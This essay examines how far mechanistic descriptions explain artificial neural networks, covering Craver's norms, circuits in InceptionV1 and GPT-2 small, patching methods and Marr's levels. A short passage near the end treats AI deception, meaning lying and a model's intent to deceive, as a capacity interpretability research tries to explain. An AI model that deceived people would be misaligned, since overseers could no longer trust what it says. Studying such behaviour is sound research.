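# The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation for Artificial Neural Networks

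## Neural networks and the idea of a mechanism

An artificial neural network is a program that uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them over many examples. These networks recognise images and translate texts. Large language models, which are networks that learn to continue text, answer questions and write software.

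Anyone with a copy of a trained neural network has everything that determines its behaviour. They can run it repeatedly on the same sentence, read each intermediate number, change one and run it again. Yet the people who trained it often cannot say why it gave one answer and not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, co-founder of the large language model company Anthropic, writes that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it picks certain words over others. He contrasts such models with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Nobody wrote a network's steps in this way, and Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

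The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by explaining the behaviour of neural networks through their internal representations and computations. Its name implies the philosophical position that explaining a network means describing a mechanism. Philosophers of neuroscience have long argued over what a mechanism is and how much describing one explains.

### Weights, activations and training

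A neural network consists of simple computing units, also called neurons, arranged in successive layers. In the basic design, each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. The weights stay the same after training, while activations change with the input.

Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page, has an example with three units in a layer. The activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 arrive from the layer before, and the first unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its sum is

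0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.666.

The fixed function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's activation is about 0.67. The third unit has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its sum is about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero. Real units usually add a constant too, and language models contain some other operations. The arithmetic is still easy to follow, and the difficulty comes from having billions of such numbers.

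People choose a neural network's architecture, data and learning algorithm, but training sets its weights. The training procedure runs examples through the network and measures how far each output is from the desired one. For every weight, it works out whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error, moves the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process. Nothing in this procedure favors weights that people can understand.

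The full list of a network's weights and connections is a complete low-level description of the network. It specifies the smallest relevant parts and how they connect, and anyone can use it to simulate the network exactly. Neuroscientists would very much like to have the equivalent for a brain. But the list doesn't by itself explain how the network works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah suggests that a network's parameters resemble a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmer's readable source code. Someone who has a compiled program can run it but still has to reverse engineer it to find out how it works.

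### What a mechanism is

Most philosophers who write about mechanisms describe how scientists use the word rather than trying to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most cited descriptions, which is that mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts and activities are what the parts do, and the description requires both. For example, penicillin is an entity, and it cures pneumonia by acting on the bacteria.

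Their main example is depolarisation, the change in voltage behind a nerve cell's electrical pulse, or action potential. At rest, the inside of the cell is at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The membrane contains sodium channels, proteins with a corkscrew-shaped stretch that carries evenly spaced positive charges. As a pulse spreads along the membrane, the rising voltage repels those charges, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow into the cell and raise the voltage inside to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts.

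In that account, each stage produces the next, and no step is missing. An account with gaps, in which some parts or activities are named but not described, is a mechanism sketch. Machamer and colleagues give the example of biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis. It showed where the cell gets the energy and where synthesis happens, but included nothing that could put a protein's amino acids in the right order.

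A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, the behaviour or capacity that somebody wants to explain. For the sodium channel, the phenomenon is the rise in voltage. For a language model, it might be a single answer, such as "Austin" to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", or the general ability to answer such questions. An account of the single answer need not cover the general ability. A mechanistic explanation shows how the phenomenon arises from the mechanism's parts, activities and organisation. Machamer and colleagues hold that to describe the mechanism for a phenomenon is to explain it.

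Understanding is a person's ability to use an explanation, for example to predict what would happen if some part were different, without running the system. The physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids line up by dropping into holes in the DNA helix, and James Watson adapted the idea to RNA. The proposal was wrong, but it made protein synthesis intelligible because anyone could see how such holes would sort amino acids. Conversely, a true description can be too long for anyone to use. Whether such a description still explains anything depends on one's theory of understanding.

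Machamer and colleagues wrote about molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether their analysis extends to cognition, though they did remark that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once it runs on hardware. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, arguing that interpretability researchers ultimately seek mechanistic explanations in exactly the philosophers' sense. A neural network fits the definition of a mechanism almost too well. Units and weights are the entities, multiplying and adding are the activities, and the layers supply the organisation. Every activation follows by arithmetic from the ones before it, so there is no gap between input and output.

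Read literally, the definition makes the file of weights, together with the rules for running it, a full explanation of every answer the network gives. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Machamer and colleagues would also have grounds to reject it, because they think a part makes sense only through its place in larger mechanisms, as the sodium channel does through its contribution to the nerve impulse. Later mechanists added explicit norms for a good mechanistic explanation, but critics suspect that what is missing is something other than more mechanism.

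### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers responded to the problem by looking for better parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the programme that shaped the field. Most earlier work had sought a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights, closely, for thousands of hours if necessary. They worked on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

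The parts they proposed are features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a car wheel. Sometimes a single neuron represents it. Often the network represents it by a direction, which is a fixed mixture of the activations in a layer, such as 0.8 of one neuron plus 0.6 of another. Researchers also call the neuron or direction itself a "feature", and Williams and colleagues trace some confusion in the field to this double use. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation (here, the property) from its vehicle (the neuron or direction).

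Directions matter because single neurons often make poor parts for a mechanism. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden resemblance among the three. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. They also describe a neuron that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is called superposition. Its likely benefit is that the network can store more features than it has neurons, since later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

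A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who identify it, carries out one task. The best worked-out example in *Zoom In* is a circuit for neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Each neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. So the neuron becomes active when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one. To test this account, the researchers set all the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade circuit behaved much like the learned one. They also acknowledged that they did not know what many of the smaller weights do. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, their account is therefore a sketch of a mechanism, though a rather full one.

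### Interventions on a network

Researchers can test which components matter by intervening on the network. One such intervention is ablation, which removes or silences a component to see what changes, much like a lesion in a brain. In the three-unit example, setting the incoming activation of 0.6 to zero drops the first unit from 0.67 to 0.06, so that unit depends almost entirely on its third input. In trained networks the effects can be very specific. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) cites work by Hilton and colleagues, who ablated features in an artificial agent and blinded it to one kind of enemy without impairing its other skills.

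Activation patching is less disruptive. The researcher runs the network on a second input, records an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in the first run. If the third input to the unit above had the value 0.1 on another image, patching in that value would give 0.16. The method is most useful when the two inputs differ in only one respect. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the Dallas question and replaces one internal activation with its value from the same question about a city in California. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that activation carried information about the state. If the answer stays the same, either the information was elsewhere or the network had a second copy of it.

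Both methods establish that a component is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour. Establishing its causal role, the operation it performs in producing the behaviour, requires further argument. For example, cutting a wire may silence a radio, but this does not show that the wire produces the sound.

### From neuroscience to networks and back

Ablation is one of several methods borrowed from neuroscience. To show that certain neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues collected the photographs that activated those neurons most, drew artificial curves at many angles, and charted how the neurons' response changed as an image rotated. All three are classic methods of visual neuroscience, and the researchers noted that neuroscientists had helped them see weaknesses in their own work.

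In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah explained why tools borrowed from neuroscience should work better on artificial networks than on brains. A researcher can record every neuron without noise, on as many inputs as she likes, and return to the same neuron years later. She knows the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring map of a brain would not show. Researchers elsewhere can study the identical network. There can also be far fewer neurons to study. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, whereas early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct ones, because the network reuses the same weights at every position in the image.

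Language models proved harder. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found a few interpretable neurons in them, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated words and concepts. They got further with sparse autoencoders, a method that searches for combinations of neurons with a cleaner meaning. It yielded over 30 million features in a mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. The researchers then began to trace circuits among features. For the Dallas question, they report that a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". By Amodei's account, they had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

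By 2026, researchers who had borrowed from neuroscience were asking neuroscientists for help. That March, Olah gave a keynote by video link at COSYNE, a large annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience, held in Portugal. At his request, the organisers did not post the talk, but an attendee described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah urged the audience to work on language models, partly because they are easier to study than brains, so failing to understand them would bode ill for brain science. The attendee agreed with the reasoning but thought it was poorly suited to the audience, many of whom care more about animals and brains than about intelligent systems as such.

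*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, points out that tools borrowed from neuroscience have the same weaknesses when applied to artificial neural networks. An intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and in the worst case a full account of a circuit would take a number of ablations that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Perfect access to a network removes the practical obstacles of the neuroscience laboratory, but it doesn't solve these problems.

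### Explaining a network and explaining a brain

Neuroscientists also use neural networks as models of the brain. Whether such a model explains the brain is a different question from whether the network itself can be explained mechanistically, though people often confuse the two. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, discuss networks as models of the ventral visual system, the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Such a network can predict how visual neurons will respond to images, in one case much better than traditional models did. Some scholars conclude that the network explains how the pathway works, others that it only predicts the responses. The answer depends on which properties of the network a scientist attributes to the brain. She may claim, for example, that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, without claiming that the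 training procedure corresponds to anything in the brain.

No such issue arises when the network itself is the thing to explain, because there is no second system for it to match. Researchers could work out every circuit in an image classifier that doesn't resemble any brain. A network could also match recordings from the visual cortex without anyone understanding how it works, and some critics object that such brain models try to explain one poorly understood system with another. The following sections concern only whether, and how, people can explain the network itself.

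There are four competing views on how far a mechanism explains a neural network's behaviour. Mechanists hold that we can explain a behaviour with a good description of the parts, activities and organisation that produce it. Followers of the neuroscientist David Marr answer that a mechanism makes sense only alongside a computational account, which states what the system computes and why. Others think that the training data, the objective and the learning rule explain more than the resulting circuit. Some philosophers grant that a mechanistic explanation may be true, but insist that a person needs more than the explanation itself to understand it.

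People who hold these views disagree about whether a complete low-level description of a chip, a nervous system or a network explains what the system does. They also disagree about how well anyone understands very small networks, in which researchers can inspect every weight, and about whether a network has one correct mechanistic description or several. For large language models, the debate is as much about whether people can follow mechanisms of that size as it is about the networks themselves.

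## The mechanist view of explanation

The best argument for the mechanist view is that other accounts of a behaviour can let us predict it without showing what causes it or how changing the system would affect it. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) gives the example of a car's speedometer. Somebody who watches it can predict very accurately when the car will reach the next town, but the pointer does nothing to move the car, and she could not tell from it what a blocked fuel line would do. In van Bree's view, the best evidence that a person can answer such what-if questions about a system is that she can change its behaviour on purpose.

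Redescribing a system doesn't explain its behavior. A language model produces every answer by multiplying matrices to predict the next word, so mentioning this can't explain why it gave one answer and not another. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for attempts to settle questions about a model's inner workings in this way.

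*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) uses the image model CLIP to show that a mechanism can explain a mistake better than highlighting the influential parts of a picture can. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting will pick out the label, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label over the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. Knowing about these neurons lets us explain the mistake and expect similar ones with other labels on other objects.

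### Finding a mechanism step by step

The procedure for finding mechanisms comes largely from biology and neuroscience. Rabiza (2026) adapts it to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (XAI means explainable AI). The roundworm *C. elegans* illustrates the procedure well. According to Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, neuroscientists understand from start to finish how the worm backs up when something touches its head.

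Researchers first define the phenomenon they want to explain, here a worm moving backward when touched on the head. They then decompose the system functionally and structurally. The functions are turning the touch into an electrical signal, passing the signal on and driving the muscles. The structural parts are neurons, muscles and their smaller components. Both lists start as guesses, and researchers revise them as they learn more.

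Localisation matches the operations to the parts. The sensory neurons ALML and ALMR detect the touch, and the motor neurons VA and DA control the movement. Researchers sometimes infer a part they haven't observed, but this commits them to claiming that something in the animal really performs the operation. They also have to describe the activities and organisation that connect the parts, such as the networks between the sensory and motor neurons and the glutamate that carries signals from cell to cell. Finally, they may recompose the system by building a model from the parts they have found and checking what it does. Olah and colleagues did this when they put a handmade curve circuit into an image network. Rabiza treats this step as optional.

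Van Bree thinks much of cognitive neuroscience stops short of identifying a mechanism. Suppose researchers find four brain regions whose activity correlates with the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of a sentence. Stimulating each region disrupts only that region's operation, and the researchers work out the order in which the regions become active. They know where and when the brain processes language, but not how the neurons in any region carry out its operation. By the same standard, a list of the components that matter most to a language model's answer is only the start of a mechanistic explanation.

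### Craver's norms

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver set out norms for judging mechanistic explanations. One is that a full account is better than a sketch. Another is that an explanation should describe how the system actually produces the phenomenon, not just how some system could. An account can meet either norm without the other, since a sketch may be accurate but incomplete, and an account with no gaps may describe the wrong mechanism. As van Bree notes, a circuit that matches a person's behaviour using different algorithms from the brain's isn't a neural mechanism of cognition.

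How-possibly explanations still have uses. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) discusses Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of agents move around a grid. Each agent wants only a certain share of its neighbours, for example a third, to be of its own kind, yet the two kinds end up segregated. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain why any real city is segregated. Likewise, a programmer who writes a short program with the same outputs as a network has shown one way to do the task, but she still has to show that the network does it that way.

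Craver also needed a test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism, since a worm contains many parts that have nothing to do with backing up. He called it mutual manipulability. A part belongs if changing its activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. For example, silencing the ALML neuron stops the worm from reversing, and making the worm reverse by touching its head makes the neuron fire. If neither manipulation has an effect, the part is irrelevant. If only one does, Craver leaves the question open.

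Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that half of this test is impossible. Craver had borrowed his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. To show that one thing causes another in Woodward's sense, a researcher must change the first without changing the second by any other route. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing up, so any intervention on the backing up also changes at least one of its parts. The whole also can't cause its parts. David Lewis similarly argued that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaker to say its first half.

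Craver and colleagues accept that wholes and parts don't cause each other, but deny that the experiments ever assumed it. A researcher who taps the worm's head intervenes on an event before the neuron fires, and the movement she records comes after. Three experiments together show that the neuron's activity lies between the two:

- Block the neuron, tap the head, and see whether the worm still reverses.
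- Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm reverses.
- Tap the head, and record the neuron while the worm reverses.

They add a matching condition, which requires the neuron's activity to be of the same kind and in an overlapping range in all three. If a tap produces bursts that rise and fall, showing that a steady 80 spikes a second also makes the worm turn proves little. Similarly, overstimulation can kill the neuron, which no amount of brushing with a hair will do.

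Passing these tests is enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but some parts of the mechanism don't pass. A bicycle is useless without the bottom bracket, the fitting in which the pedal spindle turns, yet nobody can make the bicycle move by altering the bracket. The tests can also miss redundant parts. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, and a blood test may show no change.

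*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) rejects the claim that the revision keeps the spirit of the original without its confusion. This objection matters less for work on networks than for the metaphysics of parts and wholes, because an interpretability researcher sets an input, changes an activation and reads an output, which are distinct events in a fixed order. The problem with redundant parts, however, applies fully to networks.

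### Matching a model to its mechanism

In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver condensed the mechanists' demands into the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, which *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes in full. It requires that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those components. An equation could fit a nerve cell's voltage perfectly and still fail this requirement if its terms didn't correspond to anything in the cell.

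Kaplan and Craver wrote 3M for models of brains. Read strictly, it seems to rule out artificial neural networks, because their units don't correspond to particular neurons. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a looser version, 3M++. The scientist chooses a level of description that is abstract but still detailed enough for the model to run. She then maps the model onto the brain using the principles that neuroscientists already use to map one animal's brain onto another's. This standard is reasonable, because even two animals of the same species don't match neuron for neuron. It is still demanding, and Suzuki and Sugawara, who apply it to language models as explanations of human language, conclude that current ones fall short.

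When researchers explain the network itself, their circuit diagram becomes the model and the network becomes the target. 3M requires every box in the diagram to stand for something in the network and every arrow for a real influence. Cao and Yamins' condition that a model should run is also useful here, because a procedure that someone could turn into code yields definite predictions at every step, which makes it easier to refute than a vague story about the network.

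### How much detail an explanation needs

If describing a mechanism explains a behaviour, describing more of it should apparently explain more, so the best explanation would be the complete low-level description. Critics regard this as a reductio of the mechanist view. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, who are sympathetic to mechanisms, pointed out in 2013 that scientists often leave details out on purpose to show how a system is organised. Van Bree follows them in treating design principles as separable from the parts that carry them out. For example, computer memory and DNA both store symbols that other machinery reads by rule, and an account of this storage scheme can ignore that one uses transistors on silicon and the other uses nucleotide bases.

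Craver and Kaplan reply that mechanists have always wanted only the relevant details. The norm in Craver's 2007 book, which Baumgartner and Casini quote, is to describe "all and only" the components, activities, properties and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon. Mechanists can also say that the file of weights fails this norm, because it contains everything relevant to why a model answers "Austin" but doesn't separate this from what is relevant to French verbs and chess openings. Millière and Buckner likewise think that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless by itself for explaining what the model does in a given context.

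The reply is a good one, but it depends heavily on the word "relevant". In a large network, very many weights make some tiny difference to any given output, so a researcher who wants only the relevant ones has to choose a cut-off, and the definition of a mechanism doesn't specify one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network can be interpreted only at some scale of precision, and that the right scale depends on the interpreter's purpose. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a finer account than someone who wants to adjust a chatbot's tone slightly.

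### Mechanistic explanations of networks

Kästner and Crook give the broadest philosophical defence of mechanistic explanation for networks. They think most research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy. The well-known method LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's output to show which input features mattered most. Other methods tell a person which changes to her application would have led to a different decision. These methods are useful, but they don't reveal how the whole network is organised or how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Testing can't reveal this either, because there are too many possible inputs.

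They propose studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by combining decomposition, localisation and experiments in one long investigation. They admit that this takes more time and labour, but expect it to allow better prediction and more precise control. CLIP partly supports them, since it shows what one discovery about a network's organisation can do. But they hope for an account of the entire functional structure, and nobody has one for a large model.

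Rabiza argues more directly that networks meet the definition of a mechanism, including its starting and finishing conditions. In an image classifier, the process starts when the image arrives and ends when the network assigns a probability to each label. Like Olah and colleagues, he thinks single units are often poor parts for an explanation. Mechanistic explanations stop at whatever parts researchers in a field regard as unproblematic, so the level of detail depends on the field.

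Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the network, leaving out the software around it that picks words, calls tools or connects several models. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network rather than to convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output step by step, without gaps, and a falsifiable one could be refuted by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the definition is limiting, because people mostly deal with whole systems, and an account of the network may not explain what a system with tools or many interacting agents does.

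They also separate two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. This makes Craver's distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations measurable. They assume that a trained network contains an explanation that researchers can find, and they also conjecture that people can understand it.

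The claim that an activation represents something needs the same care. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might read the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore set three conditions: the activation must carry the information, removing the information must harm the network's performance, and patching in false information must mislead the network. Testing these conditions is much like recording from, blocking and stimulating the worm's neuron.

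### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the standard attempt to explain a language model's behaviour in this way. It studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. The phenomenon to be explained was the model's ability to supply the missing last word in text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues compared the scores, called logits, that the model gives the two names before it turns scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

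A simple way to complete the task is to find the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. To learn whether the model does this, the researchers looked at its attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head "attends" to a word when it draws heavily on that word's position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6.

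Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They replaced a head's activation on the original sentence with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only chosen later components while the other heads kept their original values. If this reduced the correct name's lead, that path mattered.

Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which the researchers called name mover heads, contributed most directly to the right answer. On average they gave 59% of their attention to "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed many names through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers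 guessed that these negative name mover heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its penalty in training when it is wrong.

The name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John" because of four earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and send on a signal that turns the name movers away from the first one. The signal has two ingredients: the name itself and the position of its first occurrence. By patching in activations from sentences with other names or a different word order, the researchers could change either one alone. The results fitted a simple formula,

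logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each term is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted, and the name term is 0 when the name is random. With both intact the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With both inverted it gives −3.30 against a measured −3.16, which means that the model now prefers "John". Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

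The position signal comes from heads that detect the repetition. Three duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first, though one does so only indistinctly. Four induction heads, two of them also indistinct, attend to the word just after the first "John". Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences, but here they signal the position of the first "John". They depend on two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which record at each word the word before it. Patching altered positions into the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Altering only the name produced less than 8%.

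Surprisingly, when the researchers silenced all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name movers, which brought the total to 26 heads. Like a second kidney, these backups are part of the mechanism, though silencing them in the intact model would reveal little.

The work follows the mechanists' template closely, and path patching also meets the matching condition. It substitutes values that the network itself produces on similar sentences, so they fall within the network's normal range. Setting a head's output to zero may take it outside that range, and Wang and colleagues found that doing so gave noisy results.

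### Testing the circuit

The researchers then checked the circuit against three criteria of their own. To run the circuit alone, they replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. F stands for the average logit difference, M for the whole model and C for the circuit.

Faithfulness requires the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and indistinct heads, came within 0.1 of the model's performance. Because the less complete circuit scores better, faithfulness is not a good enough test on its own.

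Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. If a model had two separate circuits that could each perform the task, each would be faithful but incomplete. To test for completeness, the researchers removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and the model and compared what was left, using |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. When they searched for the set that made the difference largest, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search, but much worse on the other two tests.

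Minimality excludes unnecessary parts by requiring that, for each head, removing some set of other heads makes that head matter. Every head met this requirement, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some effects were small. The researchers also had to choose a threshold, 2%, for counting a head as a backup, so they faced the problem of relevance in practice.

They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, a text that repeats both names should confuse it. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two events, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. This is the kind of what-if knowledge van Bree asks for, although the researchers admit that someone could have found such sentences without the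 circuit.

The result is a sketch by Craver's norms, but there is good evidence that the model actually uses the main route it describes. The researchers could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left out the feed-forward layers, the model's other main components, which sit between the attention layers and apply the kind of arithmetic described for simple units. The model can't do the task if all the feed-forward layers after the first are removed.

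Later work has made the circuit's success look narrower. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure as behavioural, so the 87% score doesn't show whether the circuit's intermediate steps match the model's. Evidence for that has to come from the patching experiments. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. It reports about 80% accuracy on the task, whereas the earlier figure of 99.3% required only that "Mary" score higher than "John". An account of how the model succeeds on average doesn't by itself explain these individual failures.

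The circuit is also now well known enough to cause problems as a test case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of it by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description is roughly right about the name movers and S-inhibition heads, but it credits the discovery to Anthropic, when the researchers were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also lists head 5.8 as a typical induction head, though Wang and colleagues had classed it as indistinct. Because the description refers to published head numbers, it is poor evidence that GPT-5 could have found the circuit by examining the network.

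## The view that a mechanism needs a computational account

Wang and colleagues needed an idea of the task to work out what most of the heads in their GPT-2 small circuit do. Without it, their patching experiments would have produced little more than a ranking of heads by importance.

Followers of David Marr think that, in general, researchers can't learn what a system's important parts do just by finding them. Researchers also need an account of what the system computes and why. Most of Marr's followers regard this account as part of a good mechanistic explanation. A few philosophers go further and hold that it explains things no description of a mechanism could.

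### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished three kinds of question about an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level concerns which physical parts carry out those steps, which in a neural network are the weights and activations.

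Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total shouldn't change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or if they are divided into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. In arithmetic, these expectations are a + 0 = a, a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) and a + (−a) = 0, which are basic laws of addition. A machine that reliably multiplied the prices would still be wrong for the shop.

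This doesn't settle how the register adds. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that it could use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. With decimal numerals, it can add the last digits first and carry when the sum reaches ten, and either mechanical parts or silicon circuits can do the carrying. The computational level still matters to a mechanic. A mechanic who knew every gear but not that the machine adds could describe how each wheel turned, but couldn't tell a slipped carry from normal operation.

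Nobody can predict what a language model will be able to do from its hardware, software and training objective, even with the training data added, although these facts can seem to answer all three questions easily. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that people understand the hardware well, that the software specifies a series of matrix multiplications, and that the developers chose the training objective themselves. Using these facts to explain one particular capacity would be a case of Millière and Buckner's Re-description Fallacy.

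Marr's followers want answers about particular capacities, such as deception, which He and colleagues work through as an example. At the computational level, researchers would have to define lying for an AI system and find out which inputs and internal states lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of affairs and the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. The implementation question of which layers or attention heads are involved makes full sense only after that. In the view of He and colleagues, most interpretability research has gone into implementation, some into algorithms, and the least into the computational level.

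### Finding a part and knowing what it does

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, make the same complaint while accepting the mechanists' own definition of a mechanism, from Machamer and colleagues. They object that many interpretability studies supply only the entities. Researchers ablate or patch components until they find one that changes the behaviour, then report a mechanism without saying what the component does or how it works with others. Vilas and colleagues cite the circuit in GPT-2 small as a good exception.

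Neuroscientists had this argument first. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscience had come to rely on ever better tools for manipulating circuits while neglecting the careful study of behaviour, which is needed to establish what a circuit is for. Alex Gomez-Marin argued the same year that identifying a circuit both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour doesn't yet explain the behaviour. Lauren Ross and Dani Bassett (2024) examined how loosely neuroscientists use the word "mechanism", sometimes for any causal finding. Vilas and colleagues give the example of speech processing. Researchers had long known which brain circuits matter for it, but they understood the function of each structure better only after they had proposed computational steps for the circuits to carry out.

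A computational account also helps researchers avoid explaining the wrong thing. Suppose an image classifier separates cats and dogs from inanimate objects. It might have an abstract representation of animals, or it might use the backgrounds, if the animals in its training images tended to appear in different settings from the objects. Either method would produce the same behaviour on ordinary test images, so a researcher looking for an "animal circuit" may instead find one that detects grass.

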